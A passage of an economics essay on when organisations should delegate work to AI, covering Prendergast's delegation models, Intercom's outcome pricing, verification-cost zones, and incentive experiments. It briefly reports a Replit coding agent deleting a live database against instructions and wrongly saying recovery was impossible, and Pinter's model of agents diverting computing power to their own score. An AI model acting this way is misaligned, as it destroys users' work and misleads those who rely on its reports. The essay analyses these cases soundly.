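The political scientist James Scott argued against this kind of redesign in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He said that officials simplify things so they can count and control them, and in the process destroy things they depended on but hadn't counted. In one of his main examples, foresters in Prussia and Saxony replaced old mixed forests with rows of same-aged Norway spruce. This made the timber easy to count and harvest, and the first generation of trees grew very well. Later generations did much worse, because the old mixture of plants, animals and fungi had kept the soil fertile. Scott quotes an estimate that yields fell by 20–30% within two or three generations of trees.

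Scott thought that formal procedures at work have the same weakness. When Parisian taxi drivers want to protest, they sometimes obey every rule in the traffic code, and the city's traffic stops. An AI system that follows a written procedure perfectly could cause similar disruption if the procedure has only worked because people knew when to depart from it.

Organizations may standardize work even when it is unwise. Suppose a consultant's tailored report costs $60 to produce and is worth $130 to the client, with $60 of that value coming from the tailored advice. A standard report without that advice costs $10 and is worth $70. The tailored report creates more value net of cost, $70 against $60. But if clients can't tell good advice from bad and so won't pay extra for it, the consultant can charge only $70 for either report. The consultant then makes $10 on the tailored report and $60 on the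 standard one, and so will standardize.

Standardization went much better in shoemaking, a case in the survey of hand and machine labor, than in the forests. A traditional shoemaker needed 72 tasks to make a pair of men's laced shoes. He traced the customer's feet and spent about 54 minutes carving a pair of lasts, the wooden forms that give shoes their shape. The factory used 173 tasks, 80 of them with steam power, and bought ready-made lasts in standard sizes, so its shoes were no longer fitted to each customer. It also cut the parts of each pair from different hides, so workers sorted the leather by look and feel to make the parts match, as Atack and colleagues describe. The factory had standardized most of the process but still relied on workers' judgment to match the leather, where customers would notice mistakes.

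The survey doesn't show that standardizing usually works this well. Wright's staff deliberately looked for factory goods that were at least as good as handmade ones, so they would have passed over many of the failures.

The shoe and forest cases differ mainly in how soon the loss showed, and to whom. A customer could feel a bad fit in the shop and try another size or go to a shoemaker, so manufacturers who standardized too far would lose sales quickly. The damage to the forests was in the soil, which the foresters weren't measuring, and it took about a century to become clear, by which time the old forest was gone.

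The electricity company could be in either position. If its AI system gets refunds wrong, customers will complain within weeks and the company will fix the errors. If bereaved customers fall into debt because nobody phones them anymore, much of the cost will fall on them and their families, and the company may never connect the debt with the form.

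## Fourth view: in uncertain settings it pays to delegate widely and judge by results

The electricity company could turn its clerks' work into a procedure because it knew roughly what a good refund decision looked like. Often a principal doesn't know what the agent should be doing, and some economists think this is a reason to give the agent more freedom. If the argument carries over to AI, AI systems will get the most autonomy in work that people are least sure how to do, as long as people can judge the results afterward.

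### Directing the work or judging the result

Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, gives the example of a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so headquarters makes most of the decisions, checks that the project manager carries them out, and pays a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia, headquarters doesn't know many of the things that determine whether a project will make money, so it leaves most decisions to the manager and ties the manager's pay to the project's profit. The standard model instead predicts stronger incentive pay in Canada, where the company can measure the manager's performance more precisely.

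In Prendergast's model, the agent knows how much each of several projects would yield, while the principal knows only the odds. The agent has a favorite project, and the principal doesn't know which it is. The principal can make sure the agent works hard by monitoring inputs, such as effort, but an agent free to choose would work hard on the favorite. The principal therefore either picks the project or lets the agent pick and pays for output, which gives the agent a reason to choose the one that yields the most.

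Suppose the right project yields 100 and a wrong one 40, and the principal picks the right one with probability $q$. Directing the agent then yields $40 + 60q$ on average. An agent who knows the right project and is judged by results yields $100 - R$, where $R$ is the cost of judging by results. Delegation is better when

$$R < 60(1-q)$$

If the principal is right 95% of the time, it should delegate only if $R$ is below 3, but if it is right half the time, $R$ can be as high as 30. So if $R$ is 10 in both countries, the company should direct its manager in Canada and delegate in Armenia. Prendergast uses the cost of judging by results to stand for everything wrong with paying for output, including the multitask problem, and not only the cost of collecting the figures.

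Michael Raith's *Specific Knowledge and Performance Measurement* (2008) considers a risk-averse agent who knows things the principal doesn't. Pay based on inputs is safer for the agent, but only output-based pay rewards the agent for using that knowledge, so there is a case for combining the two.

The assumption that the agent knows the right project is doubtful for an AI system. If the system picks the right one with probability $a$, the condition becomes $R < 60(a-q)$. With $a = 0.7$ and $q = 0.5$, the limit on $R$ falls from 30 to 12. If the system is no better at choosing than the principal, letting it choose saves the principal time but has no other benefit. A firm's own ignorance is therefore not enough to justify delegation.

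Delegation is also worth more when there are more options. If several projects look equally good to the principal and their yields have a standard deviation of 20, an agent who picks the better of two gets about 11 more on average than an arbitrary choice would yield, and one who picks the best of three gets about 17 more. Prendergast therefore expects more output-based pay in complex jobs, if a good overall measure of performance exists. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests less output-based pay in these jobs, because they tend to have more parts that nobody can measure.

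The principal can also delegate in part, ruling out the options that look worst and letting the agent choose among the rest while still monitoring inputs. In Prendergast's model, this can be best when uncertainty is intermediate. For instance, a company might let an AI system answer complaints with a refund or a replacement, but not cancel a customer's contract.

### When uncertainty also spoils the measure

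The argument assumes results are about as easy to measure in uncertain settings as in familiar ones. Prendergast points out that the Armenian manager might falsify the accounts to keep a failing project going, which is easier where accounting methods are nonstandard. If $R$ is 2 in Canada and 35 in Armenia, the company should delegate in Canada and direct its manager in Armenia, even though headquarters is wrong about Armenia half the time.

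Surgery has the same difficulty. A surgeon whose pay depends on death rates may avoid the riskiest patients. Colleagues would probably notice this in appendectomies, which follow standard guidelines, but not in experimental operations. Prendergast therefore expects uncertainty and strong incentives to occur together in farming and franchising, where good measures of output exist, but not in exploratory surgery.

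An undistorted measure can also be too slow. Suppose a shop earns an average of 100 a month when a person sets the prices, with a standard deviation of 20, and an AI system would raise the average to 105. It would take 64 months for the difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. A chain of 64 such shops could reach that threshold in one month if the shops' luck was independent. Organizations that can run the same system in many places can therefore judge it by results much sooner.

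### Evidence from farms, franchises and firms

Prendergast collected earlier studies of risk and incentives. Of 11 studies of executives, three found stronger incentives where risk was higher, three found weaker ones and five found no clear relationship. All three studies of sharecroppers found that farmers kept more of the crop where returns were riskier. Three of five studies of franchising and similar choices found that firms handed over more outlets when risk was higher, and the other two found no relationship.

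C. H. Hanumantha Rao's 1971 study of farming in Andhra Pradesh, India, which Prendergast discusses, suggests why. Tobacco was a riskier crop than rice, but tobacco farmers were more likely to pay a fixed rent, which meant they bore all the risk and kept any extra output. Rao argued that this was because tobacco farmers had more decisions to make. They could plant more or less tobacco as prices changed, whereas rice land was usually unsuitable for anything else.

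Few of these studies observed how much freedom the agents had. Foss and Laursen (2005), in *Performance pay, delegation and multitasking under uncertainty and innovativeness*, used 1996 survey data from 993 Danish firms with more than 30 employees. The firms reported what share of their workforce had delegated responsibility and what share received performance pay. About 90% delegated responsibility to at least some employees, and 47% used performance pay.

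Foss and Laursen treated a recent product launch, and how new the product was, as one sign of uncertainty. The table compares firms that had recently launched a new product with firms that had not, after adjusting for size, sector and other differences.

| Newest product | Using any performance pay | Delegating to more than half the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| New to the firm | +8 points | +8 points |
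| New to Denmark | +10 points* | −1 point* |
| New to the world | +19 points | +8 points* |

*Not statistically significant at the 5% level.*

Performance pay was also more common where profits varied more, especially in knowledge-intensive sectors. So the link between uncertainty and performance pay is fairly clear in these data, but the link between uncertainty and delegation, which is supposed to explain it, is much weaker. In the main analysis, uncertainty still predicted performance pay after accounting for delegation, which suggests that delegation isn't the whole explanation. In a second analysis, which reduced both practices to yes or no, variation in profits no longer predicted performance pay, but products new to the world still did. The survey also didn't measure how much of an employee's pay depended on performance, so it can't show how strong the incentives were.

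Foss and Laursen also tried to test the prediction from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model that employers restrict workers more when performance is harder to measure. They treated quality circles, in which workers meet to solve problems in their own work, and planned job rotation as signs that workers had more tasks and fewer restrictions. Firms with new products were 7–12 percentage points more likely to use quality circles and 10–16 points more likely to use job rotation, though the 7-point figure, for products new to the world, could be due to chance. Variation in profits predicted neither practice. Foss and Laursen conclude that tougher competition increased job rotation, but their estimate isn't statistically significant ($p = 0.14$).

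They conclude that the data don't support the prediction, but this is a loose test of it. An employee who rotates between three machines on the employer's schedule has more tasks but no more say in what to do. And the 1991 propositions on restrictions are about banning personal business, and neither practice is a measure of that.

### Why professional jobs may be different

British data support parts of Prendergast's account more directly. DeVaro and Kurtulus, in *An Empirical Analysis of Risk, Incentives and the Delegation of Worker Authority*, found that workers had more authority where risk was higher, and that authority and incentive pay went together. Accounting for authority strengthened the evidence that risk weakens incentives, as Prendergast's model implies. Ghosh, Lafontaine and Lo (2013), in *Delegation and Performance Pay*, found a similar pattern among American industrial salespeople,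 who had more freedom to set prices when their incentives were stronger.

But this average combines different results for different types of job. De Varo and Prasad (2015), in *The Relationship between Delegation and Incentives Across Occupations*, used data from a large cross section of British workplaces. They classed professional, technical and scientific jobs as complex and all other non-managerial jobs as simple. Workers with more authority were more likely to have incentive pay in simple jobs but less likely in complex ones, the opposite of what Prendergast expected for complex jobs.

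Prasad and DeVaro (2013) explain in their working paper that a single performance measure has to motivate the agent both to work hard and to choose well. Suppose a scientist can choose a safe project that yields 50 for certain or a risky one that yields 200 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The risky project is worth 80 on average, but a scientist whose pay depends heavily on the result may prefer the safe one. An employer who wants scientists to choose freely and well should then weaken the bonus. In the model, this happens when projects differ enough in risk and return and measures of effort are noisy.

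These results matter for AI because the hardest work to hand over, such as research and engineering, is in the complex group. Employers give professionals a lot of freedom but apparently rely less on measured results. They may rely on professional standards or career incentives instead, and it isn't clear what would replace these for an AI system.

The general pattern also has another explanation. *The Economics of Wild Goose Chases* (Prendergast, 2012) lists seven studies, in the United States, Britain, Italy and Denmark, that all found less performance pay where supervisors had more authority. One reason may be that workers know more than their bosses, but the same pattern can arise when bosses know more. Suppose an employee receives 30% of whatever output the firm can measure. The boss can assign a measured task worth 100, of which the firm keeps 70, or an unmeasured task worth 80, all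 of which the firm keeps. The boss will assign the unmeasured task, and the employee, who expects this, has little reason to work for the bonus. The studies therefore show that freedom and performance pay go together, but not that firms delegate because workers know more.

*Delegation and Incentives*, by Bester and Krähmer, is less favorable to delegation. In its model, the agent's effort depends on which project is chosen, and the need to motivate that effort makes the principal less willing to let the agent choose. Delegation is never best in the model if the agent can't be made to bear losses. An AI system can't bear losses, though a contract can make its supplier bear some of them.

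### Paying for resolved conversations

A client can't pay an AI system a bonus, but it can pay the supplier by results, and the supplier can then improve the system. Customer service has gone a long way in this direction. The terms for Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom, set a price of $0.99 per "outcome" on top of a small monthly fee. The main kind of outcome is a resolution, which the terms define by what the customer does after Fin's last answer:

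| What happens | Billed? |
|---|---|
| The customer writes something like "Ok thanks" | Yes |
| The customer doesn't reply for 24 hours after an answer | Yes |
| A frustrated customer leaves without asking for more help | Yes |
| Fin detects frustration and passes the customer to a person | No |
| The customer asks for a person | No |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer doesn't reply | No |
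| The customer returns to the same conversation for more help | No, Intercom removes the charge |

This definition takes little work to apply and leaves Fin free to find the answer in its own way. But it measures whether customers stop asking, not whether Fin solved their problems. A conversation counts as resolved even if the customer believes a wrong answer, or gives up and takes their business elsewhere. The terms remove the charge if a customer returns to the same conversation, but don't mention customers who phone instead. The supplier also charges only once per conversation, so it earns nothing extra for solving a second problem. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's guide for clients who use Fin within Intercom's own software, states that a conversation still counts as resolved if a customer asks for a person, Fin is set to collect more information first, and the customer then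 goes quiet.

Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) reports an average resolution rate of 67%, which could include customers who weren't helped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of 1,000 customers Fin helps 500, another 170 give up or leave with a wrong answer, and 330 reach a person. At $0.99 for each of the 670 conversations counted as resolved, the client pays about $663, or $1.33 per problem solved. If it became harder to reach a person and 50 more customers gave up, the bill would rise by about $50 even though Fin had helped no one else. This is the manipulation problem from the incentive models. The client has some protection because it can read every conversation it pays for and can switch suppliers, but reading conversations brings back some of the checking that paying per resolution was supposed to avoid.

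Other suppliers use stricter tests. Zendesk waits for 72 hours of inactivity and also requires an AI evaluator to judge the bot's response relevant. A relevant response can still be wrong, and the evaluator may have the blind spots described under the second view.

In March 2026 Intercom began charging when Fin completes a procedure that the client has set up to end with a handover to an employee. Clients wanted Fin to do part of the work on matters such as billing problems and disputed transactions, and an employee to confirm it. Intercom calls this an outcome and charges $0.99 for it, but the client is paying for Fin to follow instructions, which is closer to monitoring inputs. So even a supplier that promotes payment by results has found that clients want to direct the work and keep a person involved when a mistake would be serious.

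Customer service is therefore good evidence that firms will judge AI by results, but weaker evidence that uncertainty leads them to delegate more. Firms that use Fin already know how to answer many of their customers' questions, and they choose which ones Fin may handle alone.

### Where the first and fourth views disagree

The first and fourth views differ on what to do when nobody knows the best method but the results are measurable. Suppose an AI system controls the cooling in a warehouse. The manager can't tell whether any one of its hundreds of daily adjustments is right, but can read the energy bill and the temperature log. On a cautious version of the first view, the manager should approve the adjustments or restrict the system to rules that someone can check. On the fourth view, the manager should let the system choose the adjustments, then compare the bills after a few months.

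Under the fourth view, the manager accepts some mistakes that a check beforehand might have caught, so this approach suits work where no single mistake does much harm. If one bad adjustment could spoil a million dollars' worth of vaccines, that risk belongs in $R$, and it may be large enough to rule out delegation no matter how little the manager knows about cooling.

If the method is known but the results are hard to measure, both views favor close direction. A bank that knows what its staff must tell a customer about a loan can give an AI system the same instructions and check the transcripts, without waiting to see whether the customer was well advised. Since software can record every step an AI system takes, monitoring it may cost less than monitoring people, which would make close direction more attractive.

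Both views imply that a principal shouldn't delegate when nobody knows the method and nobody can measure the results. A company choosing its strategy for the next decade may be right only half the time, and an AI system might choose better, but the company can't judge the system by the outcome if that will take ten years and depend mostly on luck. In the earlier example, directing the work yields 70 even when the principal is guessing, so the company should make the choice itself once $R$ is above 30.

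## Fifth view: competition will put AI on work that nobody checks

A company that can't judge a ten-year strategy may be wise not to let AI choose one, but a less careful rival could save money by doing so. If the rival bears only a small part of the harm when the AI is wrong, it can charge less, and the careful company has to copy it or lose customers. People who hold the fifth view expect this to happen in many kinds of work, giving AI a lot of autonomy where nobody checks it.

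### Two costs and four zones

Catalini and colleagues give every task two costs. The cost to automate is what a firm pays to have an AI system do the task, and it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

$$c_H = \frac{w\,t}{S}$$

where $w$ is the wage of an expert checker, $t$ is the time until the truth about the result comes out, and $S$ is the checker's experience. A programmer learns about some coding errors within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out whether backing a startup was a mistake. Experienced checkers can often tell how something will turn out without waiting, but they also charge more. If a checker with twice the experience costs 2.3 times as much to hire, the check becomes 15% more expensive.

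The formula includes the whole waiting period in the cost of checking, although nobody works on the check for most of that time. Catalini and colleagues argue that the checker remains responsible for the result until the truth is known. That makes sense for someone who guarantees the work, but a company can also wait to see how its past decisions turned out without paying for a guarantee. The formula therefore probably exaggerates the cost of learning whether an AI system is good at work whose results take a long time to appear.

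In the model, a firm automates a task if the cost to automate is below the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. It can afford to verify the result if the cost to verify is below its verification budget, which is the most it will pay for a check. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 70 are cheap to automate, 50 are affordable to verify, and 40 are both. The names of the four zones are Catalini and colleagues', and the numbers are invented:

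| | Affordable to verify | Not affordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: 40 | Runaway risk zone: 30 |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone: 10 | Pure tacit zone: 20 |

Mathematical proofs belong in the safe industrial zone. Corporate strategy is moving toward the runaway risk zone, because an AI agent can produce a persuasive plan and good quarterly figures long before anyone knows whether the plan worked. A plumber's repair is hard to automate but easy to check, so it belongs in the human artisan zone. Calming a feud between two departments is probably in the pure tacit zone.

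Catalini and colleagues call the difference between the two totals the measurability gap. Here it is 70 − 50 = 20, which is smaller than the runaway risk zone because the ten tasks in the artisan zone are subtracted. If AI became cheap enough to use for all 100 tasks and the cost of checking stayed the same, the safe zone would have 50 tasks, and the risk zone, where nobody can afford a check, would grow by 20 tasks to 50.

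This forecast assumes that human checking stays expensive and has no good substitute. If the automated evaluators of the second view work well, tasks will leave the risk zone at least as fast as AI progress puts them there. Catalini and colleagues haven't fitted their cost curves to data, so we can't tell from their model which will happen. They also treat wages and verification budgets as given in the core model. They only sketch their argument that markets check too little, and leave the full mathematics for a later version.

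Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, liked the paper's ideas but wondered in *Import AI 447* whether it was "theory slop". Parts of it felt AI-generated to him, especially the economic theory, which seemed to be there more for show than for support. (The paper's acknowledgments list four AI systems that worked on the manuscript.) A more important concern is an assumption that accounts for much of the paper's pessimism. In the model, AI work that nobody verifies adds nothing to useful output, even when it is correct. But some unchecked delegation is sensible. With the figures used under the second view, where good work is worth 10 and an accepted error loses 100, an unchecked system that is right 98% of the time produces an average gain of 7.8.

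### Who pays for the mistakes

Unchecked delegation does the most harm when the firm that chooses it doesn't pay for the mistakes. Take the market analysis from the first view, where a $500 analyst makes a $20,000 mistake 1% of the time and a $10 AI system makes one 5% of the time. Suppose now that a consulting firm sells the analysis and bears only 5% of the loss from a mistake, while its clients bear the rest:

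| Who does the analysis | Average cost to the firm | Average loss to clients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | $510 | $190 | $700 |
| AI system, no check | $60 | $950 | $1,010 |
| AI system with a perfect $100 check | $110 | $0 | $110 |

The unchecked AI system costs the firm the least, even though its total cost is the highest. The firm would skip even the perfect check, because it costs $100 and saves the firm only $50.

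If the only available check costs $800, the task is in the runaway risk zone, and using an analyst is the best choice overall. But a firm that employs analysts has to charge at least $510, while a rival with an unchecked AI system can charge $100 and still make a profit.

The rival wins this way only if clients don't know the error rates. Clients who knew them would add the expected loss to the price. The analyst's work would then cost them $700 and the AI system's $1,050, so competition would favor the careful firm. Catalini and colleagues think buyers often won't be able to tell checked work from unchecked work, so cheap unchecked work will drive out checked work.

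*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theoretical paper about what firms will buy from outside suppliers, predicts more caution from customers. It argues that AI agents make it cheaper to assemble work from many suppliers, but customers will adopt this approach less when the result is expensive to verify, because they can't confirm that it is good enough to defend. The prediction is untested but plausible for customers who have to answer for the work, such as a hospital that relies on a safety report.

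Cautious customers don't help when the loss falls on other people. If AI-written software has a security hole, the people whose data leaks may never have heard of the firm that wrote it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) cites an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as a case of one firm's AI agents harming another firm.

Catalini and colleagues express the firm's choice as a cost to minimize. The firm picks the verification budget $B$ that makes this as small as possible:

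$$\mathcal{C}(B) + \ell\,(1-\tau)\,(1-s_v)\,L_a$$

$\mathcal{C}(B)$ is what the firm spends on checks, $L_a$ is the amount of AI work it uses, and $s_v$ is the share of that work it verifies, which rises with $B$. The term $\tau$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the AI follows human intentions, and $\ell$ is what the firm itself pays for each unit of harmful, unverified work. If $\ell$ is close to zero, the firm has almost no reason to check anything. But the formula implies that a firm will spend more on checks as it uses more AI, because it has more to lose. Growth in AI use therefore doesn't by itself lead to less checking.

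Firms have another reason to check too little. When one firm develops a better test or records a new kind of failure, its rivals can often learn from it without paying.

### Workers who delegate more than their employer wants

A firm may also end up with unchecked AI work that it doesn't want, because employees decide for themselves how to do their jobs. Catalini and colleagues cite Ethan Mollick's description of "secret cyborgs", employees who use AI to produce more and hide this from their managers.

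Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show why a perfectly rational employee might do this. In their main example, success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the institution, while failure costs the worker 6 and the institution 12. The institution also bears 30% of the worker's effort cost, for instance through higher pay. If $p$ is the probability of success, their payoffs are

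$$U_{\text{worker}} = 14p - 6 - \text{cost}, \qquad U_{\text{institution}} = 26p - 12 - 0.3 \times \text{cost}$$

A person succeeds with probability 0.75 and the AI system with probability 0.65. Leaving out checking for now, suppose the task costs the worker 3 to do by hand and nothing to delegate. Doing it by hand gives the worker 10.5 − 6 − 3 = 1.5 and the institution 19.5 − 12 − 0.9 = 6.6. Delegating gives the worker 9.1 − 6 = 3.1 and the institution 16.9 − 12 = 4.9. The worker therefore delegates, and the institution gets 1.7 less than if the worker had done the task by hand.

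This worker will generally delegate any task that costs more than 1.4 to do by hand. The institution would want the worker to delegate only if that cost were above about 8.7, and it never exceeds 5 in Huang and colleagues' example.

Workers can also check the AI system's output and redo the task if they find an error. How much they check depends on their checking skill, which runs from 0 to 1 in the example and determines how many errors a given effort finds. For a task that costs 3 by hand, the formulas give:

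| What the worker does | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Delegates without checking (skill below 0.19) | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks (skill 0.3) | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| Delegates and checks (skill 1) | 3.9 | 8.4 |

Workers whose skill is below 0.19 don't check at all, because they would find too few errors to be worth the effort. The institution gains from AI only if the worker's skill is above about 0.37. Between these two levels, the worker checks some of the output and the institution is still worse off than before it had AI.

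A better AI system can also leave the institution worse off. Take a fast worker who has no checking skill and can do the task by hand at a cost of 1. This worker gets 3.5 by hand and 3.1 by delegating, so they work by hand, and the institution receives careful human work worth 7.2. If the AI system's success rate rises from 0.65 to 0.70, delegating becomes worth 3.8 to the worker, so they switch, and the institution's payoff falls to 6.2.

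The worker bears all of the effort and has less at stake in the result, so this can happen without laziness or too much faith in AI. The model supports only part of the fifth view because it doesn't include competition between firms. It explains how unchecked work can spread inside a firm, but the firm still wants to stop it.

Stopping it is hard. To persuade a worker with no checking skill to do the task by hand at a cost of 3, the institution would have to add a bonus of at least 16 for success, but success is worth only 14 to it. Huang and colleagues suggest rewarding workers for checking where the employer can observe it. That can get more people to check, but it also makes checking a measured task, and workers may then learn to look as if they are checking.

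The model's figures are illustrative, and the model has very little data behind it so far. Huang and colleagues show how to estimate its quantities for one clinician in a study of chest X-rays. Working alone, this clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases. With the AI system's output, the clinician took about a third less time and matched the experts in 15 cases. The model predicts this pattern for a weak checker, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues don't present this as a test of the model.

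### Liability, insurance and prices

The law can make firms pay for more of the harm they cause. In the market analysis example, a firm that can buy the perfect $100 check will do so once it bears more than a tenth of the loss. If the only check costs $800, the firm has to bear about 61% of the loss before it goes back to the analyst. Liability therefore has to be much stricter to keep AI out of the runaway risk zone than to get firms to buy cheap checks.

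Somebody also has to discover the mistake and trace it to the firm. If clients manage this half the time, a firm that is legally liable for the full loss will pay only half of it on average, and it will keep using the unchecked AI system. Mistakes are hardest to discover in work that is expensive to check, so liability is weakest for the work that, on the fifth view, competition will hand to unchecked AI.

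Insurers face a similar difficulty. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) works out how they could price the risks of AI agents. For financial tasks, it suggests that the customer pay the first $2,000 of a loss and the insurer no more than $500,000, which cuts the insurer's claims by 53% and leaves the customer with a reason to be careful. But it warns that losses can be hard to trace to a cause when a person and an agent made a decision together, or after a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Catalini and colleagues add that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest losses, those that hit many firms at once. They want regulators to require standard incident reports and records of what agents did, since insurers can't set premiums without them.

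If insurers and courts can do this, competition may start to favor checking. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that Catalini expects software companies to sell "liability as a service". A company that guarantees the AI work it sells has to pay for mistakes, so one that checks well can offer the guarantee more cheaply.

Pinter describes a restraint on AI agents that doesn't depend on the law. In Pinter's model, an AI agent divides a firm's computing capacity between useful work and raising its own score on a measure the owner doesn't care about. When agents everywhere neglect useful work, firms hire fewer people to work alongside AI, and wages fall. Cheaper labor makes additional useful AI work more profitable, so an agent that gives any weight to its firm's profits has a reason to do more of it. This restraint weakens if the neglect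 makes a shared disaster more likely, because a disaster would reduce profits but not the agent's score.

Pinter also finds that more checking by every firm doesn't necessarily make people better off, because it pushes wages back up, which makes useful AI work less profitable and undoes part of the benefit. Moving some money from AI capacity into checking can still help. To gauge the size of these effects, Pinter asked leading language models for plausible values, and their central answers implied that agents would neglect little useful work. AI models' opinions are weak evidence about how AI agents will behave, so Pinter's results mainly show that Catalini and colleagues' conclusion depends on how wages and prices respond, which their core model leaves out.

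### Losses from unchecked work

There are signs that checking has fallen behind in software development. Murray writes that companies often release AI-written code that their reviewers haven't been able to go through. Catalini and colleagues cite Google's DORA reports, which found that greater use of AI was associated with less stable software releases, even as people felt more productive. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) says that companies often budget for AI licenses before they budget for the people and tools to check the results. But it notes that people still commonly filter what coding agents produce. It predicts that companies will automate the checks on low-risk changes and save human attention for high-risk ones, which would be closer to the first view than the fifth.

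Two losses in 2025 became public in some detail. The accounting firm Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a report on a computer system that penalizes welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited research that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model, and repaid the last installment of its fee. It didn't publicly blame the model for the errors.

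The other loss involved a coding agent from the software company Replit. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was using the agent to build an application and had told it not to change anything without permission. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had said this was impossible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate live databases from development databases and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

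Replit responded by limiting the damage an unreviewed command could do, rather than having a person approve every command. Customers can therefore keep giving the agent autonomy at less risk. Deloitte had to pay for its mistake because a reader happened to look up the references.

In both cases a check would have been easy. Anyone could have looked up the citations, and the agent could have asked before it deleted anything. These losses therefore show that organizations sometimes skip easy checks, which is a different problem from having no practical way to check. Both losses also came to light quickly, because people soon notice a missing database and can easily confirm that a citation is false. An AI system's bad advice on strategy or public policy could take years to cause a visible loss, so the small number of documented cases is weak evidence of how much of this work goes unchecked.

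## How much people neglect unmeasured work when paid for measured work

Companies often can't see what they lose on work that nobody checks, but researchers sometimes can. Economists have secretly inspected factory goods, set extra exams for schoolchildren and followed hospital patients for years to learn how paying for the measured part of a job affects the rest. The first and fifth views hold only if the damage is large. If people neglect unmeasured work only a little, a principal has less reason to keep it away from strong rewards, and firms that skip checks do less harm.

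### Faster work and more defects in Chinese factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment at five factories in Fujian, China. The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing alarms and fitting parts into clocks. The factories recorded each worker's output, but they inspected no more than 5% of the goods and didn't note who had made them. Each worker spent about a day on a scheme that paid a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and about a day with only a letter of encouragement. The bonus came to about 40% of base pay. Nobody told the workers that this was an experiment or that inspectors were secretly checking every unit.

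With the bonus, workers produced 16% more than with the letter, but their defect rate, the share of possible mistakes they made, was 1.6% instead of 1.2%, an increase of about a third. Hong and colleagues estimate a 72% increase, using a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate. Workers made no mistakes in about a quarter of the hours, and because zero has no logarithm, the researchers added a tiny number to every defect rate. Going from no mistakes to one then counts as an enormous percentage increase. They report that other methods give similar results, but the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

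The factory could still gain from the bonus. Suppose each unit has only one possible defect. For every 1,000 units with 12 defects produced under the letter, workers produce 1,160 units with about 19 defects under the bonus. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the extra output is worth more than the extra defects cost unless a single defect does as much damage as 24 units are worth. A badly folded instruction sheet does far less damage than that, but an alarm with a loose circuit might do more.

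Nearly all of the effect came from factories that normally pay by the hour. Output there was 50% higher with the bonus than on an ordinary day, and 21% higher with the letter. By the logarithmic estimate, the bonus also nearly doubled the defect rate in these factories. In factories that normally pay by the piece, the bonus raised output by only 5% and had no clear effect on defects. Those workers were probably close to their top speed already. They may also have started cutting corners long before the experiment, so the result doesn't show that piece rates are harmless.

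### Teachers with prizes for exam results

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied the kind of scheme that Holmstrom and Milgrom began with. For two years, a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 Kenyan primary schools, chosen at random from 100, if their pupils did well in district exams or improved. The prizes, such as a suit or a tea set, were worth 21–43% of a month's salary.

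By the second year, these schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than the others on the prize formula. About two thirds of this gain came from getting more pupils to sit the exam. In most subjects, the formula gave a pupil who missed the exam 15 points out of 100, while the average mark was 38. Getting one average pupil to sit the exam therefore raised the school's score as much as improving 23 pupils' marks by one point each.

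Pupils who sat the exam also scored slightly higher (0.14 standard deviations), but the gain was close to zero on a separate exam that didn't count toward the prizes. Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions but still missed about a fifth of school days. Three quarters of the teachers interviewed said they were setting more homework, but their pupils reported no difference. The gain on the prize formula disappeared once the prizes stopped.

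The prizes apparently did little for broader learning, but Glewwe and colleagues found no sign that they harmed it. One likely reason is that the extra sessions took place outside normal school hours, so they didn't replace lessons. However, the estimates are imprecise, and none of the measures covers curiosity or creative thinking.

According to Glewwe and colleagues, a similar experiment in India by Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman had better results. Scores rose even in subjects that didn't count toward the bonus, and on unfamiliar questions designed to test understanding. Some of those questions were multiple choice, so better exam technique may explain part of the gain.

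The American evidence is less encouraging. Daniel Koretz estimated that a Kentucky scheme raised scores by 0.5–0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards, but by much less on another test. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for cheating in Chicago by finding classrooms where scores changed unexpectedly and pupils' answers formed suspicious patterns. One method they looked for was changing pupils' answers, according to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*. They estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. Like the cheating in Greenville, this cheating is in addition to any work that honest teachers neglect.

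### Doctors with smaller fees in Quebec

In Quebec, the government weakened the reward for measured work instead. Until 1999, most specialist doctors earned a fee for each service and nothing for teaching or administration. The government then offered hospital departments a mixed scheme that paid doctors C$300 for each half day of work and cut their fees to an average of 41% of the usual level. It wanted doctors to spend longer with each patient and to do more teaching and administration.

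Dumont, Fortin and colleagues (2008), in *Physicians' Multitasking and Incentives*, compared 423 doctors who switched with 1,697 who didn't. The switch led doctors to provide about 6% fewer billable services, spend 3.6% longer on each, and give 7.9% more time (about 40 minutes a week) to teaching and administration. The multitask model predicts the direction of these changes, but they are small for a 59% cut in fees.

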